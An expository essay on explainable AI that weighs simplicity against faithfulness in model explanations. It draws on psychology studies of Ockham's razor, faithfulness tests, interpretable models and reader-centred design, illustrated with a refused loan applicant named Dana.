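The probabilistic argument also depends on how people treat the causes an explanation leaves out. In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo use the example of an antique clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs would cause both problems. Worn gears would make the clock run slow, and a winding malfunction would make it skip hours.

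"The spring-plugs are misplaced" can leave open whether the gears are also worn, or it can mean that nothing else is wrong. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo call the first version agnostic and the second atheist. Calculating the probability of an atheist explanation requires multiplying by the probability that each other cause is absent. They compare the two versions when each fault is present in 20 per cent of clocks and in 80 per cent. The faults are independent and always produce their effects, so only the prior probabilities matter.

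| Frequency of each fault | Absent causes | Spring-plugs | Gears and winding | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Ignored | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 5:1 |
| 20% | Counted | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128 | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 | 4:1 |
| 80% | Ignored | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 5:4 |
| 80% | Counted | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 | 1:4 |

If each fault has probability p, ignoring absent causes gives odds of p/p², or 1/p, which always favours the simple explanation. Including the absent causes gives odds of p(1 − p)² / p²(1 − p), or (1 − p)/p, which favours the simple explanation only when p is below one half. When faults are common, a clock with just one fault is unusual. In the 80 per cent case, the most probable state is that all three faults are present, with a probability of 0.8³ = 0.512.

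Vrantsidis and Lombrozo then ran three studies with 982 people in total. All three used explicitly atheist explanations, which rule out the other possible causes, such as "misplaced spring-plugs (not worn gears or a winding malfunction)". Someone who took the absent causes into account would prefer the simple explanation when the faults were rare and, just as strongly, the complex one when they were common.

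This reversal did not happen in Study 1, which had 291 participants. When participants judged which explanation was more probable given the clock's problems, their average preference for simplicity, on a scale from −5 to 5, was 1.84 when causes were rare and 1.13 when they were common. Among the people whose answers could show a pattern, 43 per cent favoured the simple explanation throughout, and 14 per cent switched as the calculation requires.

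Study 2, with 389 people, used scenarios in which the absences mattered. In one, a factory had used exactly four ounces of oil. Machine A takes four ounces and machines B and C take two each, so refilling all three would have taken eight. The share of people who switched correctly rose from 16 to 34 per cent, but 52 per cent still favoured the simple explanation throughout.

Study 3, with 302 people, replaced "not on" with "in low-power mode", so that an idle machine also used some power. The average preference fully reversed, and 55 per cent of participants switched correctly. Both explanations in this version mention three active causes, so neither is simpler by the usual count. Still, the result supports the idea that people often prefer simple explanations because they overlook what is absent. Overlooking absent causes is harmless when causes are rare but leads to errors when they are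 common.

### When people prefer more causes

Vrantsidis and Lombrozo list 11 earlier papers on this kind of question, most of which found a preference for simplicity. The list leaves out three papers that used people's own ratings of an explanation's simplicity, and those mostly found the opposite. The preference for simplicity is robust in problems like the alien diagnosis, but much less so elsewhere.

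The structure of the problem can reverse the preference for simpler explanations. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, Liquin and Lombrozo gave 544 adults one simple and one complex explanation. The preference for one cause over two was strongest when there were two separate effects to explain, as with Treda's symptoms. It was modest when the two causes had to act together to produce a single effect. When either cause alone would have been enough, people preferred the explanation with both. Supplying matched figures for how common and how reliable the causes were weakened the preference for simplicity and sometimes reversed the preference for complexity.

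Dana's refusal is a single effect, so her case does not resemble the alien problem where the preference for simpler explanations is strongest. Whether it resembles the other two problems depends on the model. If a missed payment and a low income are each enough for a refusal, these results suggest that she would rather hear about both.

Johnson and colleagues explain such shifts with two opposing rules of thumb. People take simplicity as a sign that an explanation has a high prior probability, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence. In their Study 1, some participants judged whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have one disease or two. Others judged which of two elves, one with a single disease and one with two, was more likely to develop a given pair of symptoms. On a scale from −5 (simple) to 5 (complex), the first group averaged −2.19 and the second +1.41.

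The rule favouring complexity should matter less when causes always produce their effects, since every explanation then fits perfectly. In Study 2, the average preference for the simple explanation was 3.81 points when the diseases always caused their symptoms and between 2.48 and 3.00 when they only sometimes did. Later studies found that people favour simplicity more for physical systems than for social ones. A decision about whether someone will repay a loan is closer to the social kind, but a model that calculates a score is also a physical system that follows fixed steps. The experiments don't show which of these a loan applicant would have in mind.

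The second rule is less well established than the first. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, also found that people gave simple explanations a higher prior probability (33 against 23 per cent). But their participants also thought that the simple explanation fitted the evidence better (81 against 66 per cent). In a supplementary study they reproduced both this result and that of Johnson and colleagues. They attribute the difference to what each set of scenarios implied about whether the causes act independently.

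They also found a preference for simplicity that neither rule accounts for. After they controlled for the prior probabilities and the fit that people had reported, people still rated the simple explanation about 27 points higher on a 100-point scale, both for how probable it was and for how satisfying it was. So part of the appeal of a simple explanation doesn't come from these probabilities. It may come from simple explanations being easier to process.

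The clearest exception in the list of 11 papers used explanations that people had written for real readers. Participants rated 24 answers from *Explain Like I'm Five*, a Reddit forum where users ask for plain explanations of complicated subjects. Answers that people saw as more complex got higher quality ratings, as did answers with more root causes. That could have been because better writers also gave longer answers, so a follow-up experiment with 90 people used controlled texts, made by joining pairs of explanations with different mechanisms, for example of why China's population kept growing under the one-child policy. On average, 75 of the 90 participants rated the joined explanations higher than the separate ones.

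The difference in task probably matters. Someone diagnosing Treda has to work out which causes are real, and each extra disease adds a claim that might be false. A reader of a forum answer tends to accept the causes it lists and wants enough of them to see why the outcome happened. Dana, reading a letter from the bank, is more like the forum reader, because she will probably assume that the reasons it gives for her refusal are real and isn't choosing between rival theories.

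### Simplicity as efficiency

Claudia Sehl, Ori Friedman and Stephanie Denison have a different account of why people like simple explanations. They ran seven experiments with 2,820 people, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions*. Participants learned about a simple and a complex way to produce an outcome, and judged which was more appealing, either as an explanation of the outcome or as a method for producing it.

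People's judgments of explanations and methods followed the same pattern. Without statistics, people preferred the simple option. When they were given figures for how reliable or widespread the causes were, this preference often shrank and reversed. Sehl and colleagues conclude that people like to reach goals efficiently. Temple Law School's *BRAIN LESSONS* quotes their reasoning that the goal of an explanation is to describe what caused an outcome, so using fewer causes is more efficient.

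This is a better defence of a short letter to Dana than the argument from prior probability. If she wants to know how to get the loan, "had your last missed payment been 14 months ago" identifies one condition that would have been enough, while a list of 40 features would make her search for it. But a single change is more efficient than two only if it would get her the loan. The reversals in the experiments suggest that people see this when they have the figures, but an applicant reading one sentence from a bank does not have them.

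### From unknown causes to a known model

The probabilistic defence of the razor is about hypotheses. Nobody knows what made Treda ill or why the plane crashed, and a simple hypothesis may deserve more credence until the evidence comes in. The bank, by contrast, has the model. It can run Dana's application as often as it likes and change any feature to see how it affects the score. It already knows that the model uses 40 features, so the claim that it uses three is no more probable for being simpler.

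Dana's attribution shows how an explanation can be too simple. The average applicant scores 0.74, and her missed payment contributes −0.12. If the missed payment were the only cause, she would have scored 0.62 and got the loan, since the bank requires 0.60. Her income contributes another −0.06, which brings her score down to 0.56 and explains the refusal. The missed payment alone is a simpler explanation but not a sufficient one, and Newton's rule excludes it because causes must be true and sufficient before their number matters.

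A defender of simplicity could reply that a short letter need not claim to be complete. "Your missed payment lowered your score" is true, and it is at least as probable as "your missed payment and your income lowered your score", because adding to a statement can't make it more probable. But this is the agnostic reading from the clock example, and the short statement has the advantage only because it says less. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo point out that people may take an explanation to imply that other obvious causes are absent. If Dana reads the letter that way, she will think her income didn't matter. In a model where most features affect most scores, the causes are common, as in the 80 per cent case, so the exclusive reading of a short explanation is usually false.

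The argument does carry over to people who can't see inside the model. An auditor who can only submit test applications and look at the decisions is much like the doctor on the alien planet. It makes sense for the auditor to try a rule with two conditions before one with ten, and to drop it if the decisions contradict it. The argument about noise also partly applies to surrogates. LIME fits its formula to a sample of altered applications, and a formula with 40 weights may fit chance patterns in that sample that a formula with five would miss. But the bank can reduce this problem by generating more altered applications, which would improve the estimates without hiding any features that matter.

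The experiments also can't show that people understand a model better when they get the explanation they prefer. They measured which explanation people chose, how satisfying or probable they found it and, in a few cases, what they remembered. No participant had to predict what a model would do. A short explanation might still help Dana more than a long one, because she can keep it in mind and act on it, but only user studies can test whether it does.

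## The view that faithfulness comes first

People who put faithfulness first consider simplicity only once they know that an explanation is true. Even if user studies showed that Dana remembers a short letter better and acts on it sooner, a letter that misstates the model would lead her to act sooner on a mistake.

### The harm a false explanation does

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that faithfulness matters most when someone uses an explanation as evidence of why a model behaved as it did. A false explanation may lead a developer to repair the wrong part of a model after an error, or a clinician to accept a diagnosis that doesn't rest on medically relevant signs. US law requires lenders to tell refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the refusal, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that this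 duty makes sense only if those are the actual reasons for the model's decision.

Suppose the bank tells Dana that her three recent credit applications were the main reason for her refusal. She stops applying and waits until they no longer count against her. Her score rises by 0.04 to 0.58, and the bank refuses her again. An appeal wouldn't help either, because she would be disputing a minor reason.

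Simplified explanations are especially risky for auditors, because they may leave out the breach an auditor is looking for. In *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) cite research in which people checking models for compliance did better with more faithful explanations, and conclude that faithfulness matters more than low complexity for auditing.

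In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility and argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. When people rate explanations, they are rating plausibility. Comparing an explanation with the reasons a person would give doesn't measure faithfulness either, since the model may have used quite different reasons.

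They also warn that better decisions don't prove an explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights didn't show what the model had relied on. This is a problem for user studies that measure only how well people decide, but less of a problem for studies that ask people to predict how the model's output would change if a highlighted word were removed.

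### A biased model with a reassuring explanation

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how far a misleading explanation can change people's trust. They recruited 47 law students with at least some familiarity with bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. The students marked which of the 37 features in a dataset of about 32,000 defendants a model should and should not use. Race and gender topped the list of features to exclude, while previous jail time and failures to appear in court topped the list to include.

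Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender and ignoring the two features the students wanted. The model was a set of if-then rules, so they could show it to people directly. They also fitted three other sets of rules as explanations, which imitated the model's outputs, and controlled which features each set contained. In the main test, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of the three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

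| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Agreement with the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Explanations 2 and 3 differ by only 0.7 percentage points in how often they agree with the model, but the share of students who trusted the model differed by 78 points between them. The students had read a warning that the explanations showed only correlations. With about ten students in each group, the percentages are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

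Because other features in the data are correlated with race, Explanation 3 can imitate a model that uses race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that this is possible even when the explanation and the model agree perfectly. Suppose two inputs always have the same value, but people accept one and want to exclude the other. If the model uses only the unacceptable input and the explanation uses only the acceptable one, their outputs always match, but the explanation is wrong about which one the model uses.

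The same mistake can make a model look worse than it is. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that this doesn't follow. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so COMPAS might use only those and still produce scores that a model using race can approximate.

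### How researchers test faithfulness

The most direct test of faithfulness is to compare a surrogate's outputs with the model's. The bank's small tree scores 88 per cent on this test, but the bail experiment shows that a surrogate can score very well and still use the wrong features. The other tests change the input or the model to find out what the output depends on.

Deletion tests remove the features that an explanation names. Shanklin and colleagues set out two common versions, which they take from DeYoung and colleagues:

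comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Here x is the input, R is the set of features the explanation names, and s is how strongly the model supports its output. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the features in R should lower s, and low sufficiency, because those features alone should be enough to produce the output.

Dana's score is 0.54, so the model's support for refusing her is 0.46. Suppose the model is linear and "removing" a feature means giving it an average value. Removing her missed payment, income and credit applications raises her score to 0.76 and lowers the support for refusal to 0.24. Comprehensiveness is the drop in support, 0.22. Keeping only those three features gives a score of 0.52 and support of 0.48, so sufficiency, the drop in support this time, is −0.02. A letter with these three reasons does well on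 both tests.

For images, researchers often delete pixels gradually, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and plot how the model's support falls. They also add pixels to a blank or blurred image in the same order and plot how the support rises. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve, so a higher result is better. The paper uses two ways of altering pixels because the choice can affect the score. An image full of grey squares may also be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the image is strange and not because an important part is missing. One solution is to retrain the model without the deleted features, but that tests a new model instead of the one being explained.

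Gradient matching avoids large deletions. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. Tadesse and colleagues write the total error over a set of inputs as

Σₙ ‖wₙ − ∇f(xₙ)‖²

where wₙ is the attribution for input xₙ and ∇f(xₙ) is the model's gradient there. Zero is a perfect score.

An attribution can get a perfect score and still miss an important feature. Suppose the bank's model subtracts 0.12 from the score of anyone who missed a payment in the last six months, and nothing for older missed payments. Dana missed hers four months ago. Moving the date by a day doesn't change her score, so the gradient is zero, and an attribution that matches it gives the missed payment no weight. Infidelity, another measure that Shanklin and colleagues describe, can use larger changes. It is the average squared difference, over many altered inputs, between the change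 in output that the attribution predicts and the actual change. If one of those inputs moves Dana's missed payment to 14 months ago, the attribution predicts no change, but her score rises by 0.12, so the squared error is 0.0144.

The randomisation test changes the model instead of the input. The researcher replaces some of the model's learned numbers with random ones, reruns the attribution and compares the two rankings of features. If the rankings are nearly the same, the attribution can't depend much on what the model learned. Rudin shows how this can happen with heatmaps, which tend to highlight edges. In her example, the heatmap for why an image might contain a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the one for why it might contain a transverse flute. A method that only traced edges would fail the randomisation test. Passing shows that the attribution depends on the model in some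 way, but not that it is correct.

### What the tests leave open

These tests measure different things, so an explanation can pass one and fail another. In *Position*, a paper on the foundations of explainability research, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) make this point about tests based on randomisation, altered inputs and retraining. They say that no single test covers all aspects of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

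For example, suppose a bank refuses anyone with both a recent missed payment and a low income, and also anyone with both large debts and several recent credit applications. An applicant has all four problems. Here are two explanations of equal length:

| Reasons given | Decision without those two problems | Decision with only those two problems |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment and low income | Refused | Refused |
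| Missed payment and large debts | Approved | Approved |

The missed payment and low income are enough for a refusal, but fixing them wouldn't get the applicant a loan. Fixing the missed payment and the debts would, although those two problems alone would not have caused a refusal. An applicant who wants to check that the bank followed its own rules needs the explanation in the first row, while one who wants to apply again needs the other. Both explanations are true of the model. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general demand for faithfulness does not settle such choices, so whoever picks a test has to justify it for the setting.

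Many people don't test whether explanations are faithful. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three major machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 56 per cent claimed to evaluate faithfulness. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, of whom 23.5 per cent said they had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

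They also argue that faithfulness is usually necessary but rarely enough. A counterfactual can be faithful and tell Dana that she would have got the loan if she were ten years younger. A heatmap of a mammogram can correctly mark the lesion the model used but give a radiologist who had already found it no help with the diagnosis or what to do next. Faithfulness may not be necessary if someone only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output.

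### A complete explanation is as large as the model

The main objection to putting faithfulness first is that nobody could read a perfectly faithful and complete explanation of a large model. An explanation that gives the same output as the model for every input is the same function as the model. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) expresses this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. An explanation with no error is as complex as the model by this measure, so any simpler explanation has some error.

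Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, connect the length of an explanation to how well the model performs. They prove that, apart from small terms,

prediction error + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ complexity of the task

The prediction error is the average logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. The task's complexity is the average length of the shortest program that produces the right output from the input. If the task is complex and the model does it well, the explanation has to be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should usually give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application.

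For Dana's bank, the inequality puts no useful limit on the explanation. A program can always produce an output by containing it, so the complexity of the task can't be much greater than the length of a typical output, and "approve" or "refuse" takes only one bit. The result matters more for systems that produce long texts or images.

Both proofs are about explanations that reproduce everything a model does, which a letter listing Dana's three largest contributions isn't meant to do. Someone who puts faithfulness first can therefore give up completeness and still require every statement in the letter to be true. Jacovi and Goldberg concede more. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for graded measures that show when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model, task or kind of input.

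An explanation can omit a minor feature with little harm, but an explanation of the bail model that omits race hides the one fact most readers would want to know. Someone has to decide what is safe to omit, and the person who knows most about that is often the one who built the model.

### Making the model simple instead

Rudin accepts the objection but concludes that if a faithful explanation has to be as complex as the model, people should build models simple enough to read for high-stakes decisions. Such a model serves as its own explanation, so the explanation is both short and faithful.

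Her main example compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with a three-rule model produced by an algorithm called CORELS. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS.

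CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, for instance, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Finding the best list is computationally hard, but CORELS did it for the Florida data in under a minute.

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy always requires complexity. Her claim is strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as income or age, where she says simple and complex models often perform about equally well. Simple models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If a form has 130 entries, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a typing error, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one. She acknowledges that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that companies can make less money from a model that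 anyone can copy. She proposes a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

This solution isn't available for every model. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, say that nobody knows how to build interpretable versions of many modern models, including large language models. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing like any other. Researchers once treated attention, the weights that some language models give to different words, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether it was faithful.

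There is also evidence that people don't find simple models easier to understand. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, ran two studies with 168 people each. One group worked in education and saw models that predict which students will fail, and the other worked in property and saw models that predict which houses will sell for at least $645,000. Each person used one interpretable model (a decision tree or a linear formula) and one black box (with or without SHAP explanations). They had to predict the model's output for one case and name its most important feature.

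On both tasks, the difference between interpretable models and black boxes was not statistically significant, and participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing. They had particular trouble with the decision tree, often picking the feature at the top of the diagram as the most important even though the instructions included a ranking of the features. In the housing study, 71 of the 84 people who saw the linear formula named the same feature. Among the 76 who saw the tree, three features were chosen by 30, 24 and 20 people, and the other two people chose a fourth.

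The accuracy results mostly support Rudin. In both studies, the overall accuracy of the best black box and the best interpretable model differed by no more than about one percentage point. The main exception was in the housing study, when Bell and colleagues counted only the quarter of houses each model ranked highest. The best black box was correct for about 85 per cent of its top quarter, and the best interpretable model for about 78 per cent.

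The results on understanding are weaker evidence against her. Every participant saw a ranking of the model's most important features, so people with a black box also had a short explanation, and people with a tree or a formula had more to read. Each person did each task only once per model. Bell and colleagues also acknowledge that some participants misunderstood the question about the most important feature, because they saw one student or house but had to answer about the model as a whole.

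Rudin's argument depends on the tree being the real model, not on people finding it easy to understand. A reader who studies the tree learns what the model uses. Law students who were shown the bail model's rules could see race and gender in them, and few trusted the model. An equally careful reader of Explanation 3 had no way to find out whether the model used either.

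## The view that the reader and the task decide

On the third view, how short or complete an explanation should be depends on who will read it and what they will do next. The law students in the bail experiment needed to see race and gender because they were deciding whether to deploy the model. A defence lawyer who just wants to check that the court counted her client's past arrests correctly needs only that number.

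### Explanations fill gaps

Liao and colleagues start from the social science idea that an explainer tries to fill the gap between what a person understands and what they need to understand to reach their objective. A short explanation may leave out something the reader needs, and a long one may repeat what they already know or add things they have no use for.

*Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) gives a formal version of this view. A reader has a model of how the system behaves and beliefs about the situation. They need an explanation when they observe something that the model and beliefs together can't account for, and the explanation is what they must add to their beliefs to account for it.

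The bank's rule concerns recent missed payments and incomes under £30,000. Dana knows her own record but not the rule, so telling her the rule is enough. A loan officer who knows the rule but hasn't opened her file needs only the date of the missed payment and her income. An engineer who knows both may still ask why the training data led to such a rule, which no single sentence will answer.

The reader's plans matter too. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues that an explanation should let people act in ways they otherwise couldn't. Dana needs to know what to change if she plans to apply again, but if she plans to appeal, she needs to know which facts the bank relied on so that she can check them.

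### Separating knowledge from goals

Researchers often sort readers by expertise ("novice", "expert") or by role ("model builder", "consumer") and assign needs to each category. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues argue in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) that this mixes up what people know with what they want.

They divide knowledge into three types: formal knowledge comes from study, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from experience. Each can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting. The bank's engineer may have formal knowledge of machine learning but none of lending. Dana may have neither, but she has personal knowledge of her finances, so she would notice at once if the missed payment belonged to someone else.

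On the other side are two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it, and seven more immediate objectives:

- debugging or improving the model
- complying with regulations
- deciding how to act on an output
- justifying a decision to others
- finding out how one's data is used
- learning about the subject
- contesting a decision

Suresh and colleagues also list five tasks that serve these objectives, and two of them call for explanations of different lengths. A reader who wants to understand the extent of the information a model uses needs to see all the features, perhaps in groups such as "payment history", while a list of the most important factors may be enough for a reader who wants to understand which ones influence an output.

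Job titles hide these differences. Doctors and patients are both "consumers" of a diagnostic model, but they have different medical knowledge and make different decisions. "Developer" suggests someone who knows machine learning and wants to debug, but an auditor without that knowledge may want just as much detail about individual features. The same developer, with the same knowledge, may want all 40 features when she is investigating why the bank's model refuses so many self-employed applicants, but only one line per alert when she has 200 automatic alerts to sort before lunch.

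This makes the common claim about laypeople and developers harder to test. If laypeople do ask for shorter explanations, it could be because they know less about models, or because researchers usually picture them making a quick decision. Comparing the two groups can separate these causes only if both have the same task.

### Six contexts of use

Liao and colleagues classify explanations by the user's immediate objective and name six contexts. Their reasons, and those of the experts they surveyed, suggest which contexts favour brevity.

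| Context | Example at the bank | Favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model improvement | An engineer looks for the cause of wrong refusals | Detail | The fault may be in a minor feature, and the engineer has the skills to find it |
| Capability assessment | A loan officer tries out the system before relying on it | Brevity | A newcomer wants a quick idea of what it does well and badly |
| Decision support | The officer decides on one application while the customer waits | Brevity | Time is short and only one case matters |
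| Adapting control | A customer chooses which of her data the bank's app may use | Detail | She does this rarely, the effects last, and she has time to think |
| Domain learning | An analyst studies what predicts repayment | Detail in plain language | The analyst wants general patterns but may not know machine learning |
| Auditing | A regulator checks the model for illegal features | Detail | The feature left out may be the illegal one |

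Most of these reasons concern how much time the reader has and how much harm an omission could do. They are plausible, and people's ratings of what matters in an explanation did vary by context. But ratings don't show which explanations work.

Dana's appeal isn't in the table because Liao and colleagues leave out contesting a decision, which happens after the immediate use of a system. By the same reasoning, detail should be more useful for the appeal, since the bank's mistake could be in an item that a short letter omits.

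### A test with alien patients

In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) tested whether the best explanation changes with the task. Their method, XAIsim2real, runs a study on simulated users and then checks the predictions on real people.

All the explanations were attributions, which give each input a weight, and the researchers varied three properties. Faithfulness was how closely the weighted sum of the inputs matched the model's output. Complexity was the number of non-zero weights. Robustness was how little the weights changed between similar cases. One of the four types of explanation was optimised only for faithfulness. The other three were sparse, robust, or both, and were as faithful as those constraints allowed.

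The real participants dealt with imaginary alien patients, so they couldn't rely on medical knowledge. They didn't know that an AI was involved, and the explanations appeared as advice from an "alien researcher". There were three tasks:

- **Forward simulation:** predict whether the model would call an alien healthy or sick.
- **Counterfactual simulation:** judge whether an alien's risk score had gone up or down after one measurement changed.
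- **Forbidden features:** decide whether a doctor had used a forbidden trait, the alien's glow, in a diagnosis.

The simulated user was a decision tree of depth two, trained on ten examples of a task. One version had a limited cognitive budget, so in forward simulation it added up the contributions of only the two features with the largest weights. Nofshin and colleagues ran 18 combinations of task, model and simulated user, and chose four with clear differences to test on people. They used countdown timers to limit the participants' cognitive budget.

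They recruited 287 people, of whom 156 passed the comprehension checks. That left about ten people for each type of explanation in each condition. Everyone studied ten examples and then answered 30 questions.

| Task | Best for simulated users | All participants | Top-scoring half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden features | Faithful | Faithful was best | Faithful was best |
| Counterfactual simulation | Robust | Robust clearly beat only sparse | Robust was best |
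| Forward simulation, no time pressure | Faithful and sparse | Faithful beat sparse and robust combined | Faithful also beat robust |
| Forward simulation, time pressure | Sparse | No clear differences | Sparse beat faithful |

The simulations predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanation types. Seven held across all participants and 13 held in the top half. No significant result was in the opposite direction.

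The forbidden-features task shows why an auditor should distrust a short list. The model often gave the forbidden trait a small weight, such as 0.05, and the sparse explanations left that trait out. One participant noticed that the advice gave glow zero weight even in training examples where the doctor had used it.

Nofshin and colleagues also conclude that a limited cognitive budget limits how well people can use complex explanations. They suggest this could explain why earlier studies disagree about whether compactness helps people predict a model. But the evidence from real people is limited. Under time pressure, sparse explanations beat faithful ones only among the top-scoring half of participants, about five people per group, and the researchers chose that half using the same scores they then compared. They had also designed the model in this task so that a sparse explanation could still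 be faithful. The result suggests that hurried readers do better with a short explanation when it leaves out nothing important, but it doesn't show which explanation to give them when a short one would leave out something important.

Robustness predicted performance in the counterfactual task, but perhaps not because of the information in the explanations. Many participants who got robust explanations did well by ignoring them and working out the pattern from the training examples. Nofshin and colleagues suspect that explanations which hardly changed were easier to ignore.

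### Better models of the reader

Later studies have tried to simulate how people reason with an explanation. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's outputs, turned their strategies into a model of memory and attention, and fitted it to the answers of 335 other people. It assigned higher probabilities to people's answers than decision trees did. (For participants with full attributions, a small neural network fitted better after a penalty for the number of adjustable settings.)

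Some participants saw full attributions, with contributions for and against the prediction, while others saw a simpler version with only the contributions for it. With the full version, people consistently added up the contributions. With the simpler one, they used several strategies, and in 22 to 35 per cent of sessions, depending on the dataset, their answers best fitted a strategy that ignored the explanation. Here the simpler version was harder to use consistently because it left out the contributions against the prediction.

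Bin Rawshan and colleagues then varied the number of features from one to nine, using simulated users only. With more features, simulated users got worse at predicting the model if they had no explanation and better if they had full attributions. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis to test on people.

*Rules or Weights?* compared short and long explanations with 340 people. The short ones were a decision tree of depth two or a formula with three weights, and the long ones were a tree of depth three or a formula with six. Both lengths agreed with the model in 90 per cent of the cases shown, and length made no significant difference to how well people predicted the model. When the paper's simulation penalized time more heavily, simulated users considered fewer features and became less accurate, which fits the idea of a cognitive budget. The experiment didn't put its participants under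 time pressure, so this result comes only from the simulation.

Which form of explanation worked better also depended on the data. When people classified mushrooms and could see the explanation, they predicted the model's output correctly 79 per cent of the time with rules and 66 per cent with weights. When they judged wines and couldn't see it, they were correct 72 per cent of the time with weights and 64 per cent with rules. Knowing the reader and the task therefore isn't always enough to choose a form of explanation.

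### Saying in advance what it depends on

One objection to this view is that it can accommodate any result. Its defenders can blame a long explanation's failure on a hurried reader and a short one's on a task that needed detail. The view makes predictions only if they specify the reader, the task and the better explanation before anyone collects the data.

Suresh and colleagues don't meet this demand. They checked their framework by using it to describe the readers and needs in 58 papers, which shows that the categories are broad enough. But it gives no basis for deciding whether someone contesting a decision should get three features or 30. The six contexts do better, since each implies a direction that an experiment could contradict. Nofshin and colleagues come closest, because they stated their predictions before testing people. Those predictions came from invented models chosen to make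 the properties conflict, and fewer than half held for participants in general.

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) require researchers to define the possible actions, the unknown facts that matter, how likely they are, and the payoff for each action in each case before testing an explanation. They then measure the value of the available information by how much it could improve the expected payoff of a perfectly rational decision-maker.

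Suppose a loan officer has to decide which refusals to review. One in ten is a mistake, correcting a mistake gains the bank £100, and each review costs £20. Reviewing every refusal would lose an average of £10 per refusal, so without more information it is best to review none. An officer who could identify every mistake would review only those and gain £80 on each, an average of £8 per refusal. If one reason from the model is enough to identify half the mistakes and three reasons identify all of them, a one-reason explanation is worth £4 per refusal and a three-reason explanation £8. The model's other 37 reasons add nothing and take time to read.

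Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation has no value to an ideal reader who already has the model's inputs and output, because the explanation is calculated from them. People benefit only because they can't extract all that information themselves. This strongly supports the idea that an explanation's value depends on its reader.

In one of their tests, the best length for an explanation differed between two readers doing the same task. The task was to judge whether a model had been trained on toxic comments, using a list of one to five features from inside the model. For an ideal reader, the value of the list levelled off at three features. A language model standing in for human readers kept improving, from no gain with one feature to a gain of four percentage points with five.

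Jacovi and Goldberg warned that better decisions don't prove an explanation is faithful. Guo and colleagues found a real case of this when they reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words LIME selected raised accuracy by ten percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by seven, and the margins of error overlap.

The bank may also not know what its reader is trying to do. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) allows for this by weighting each decision the listener might face by how likely it is. If most refused applicants apply again and few appeal, advice on reapplying would count for more, even though Dana might be one of the few who appeal.

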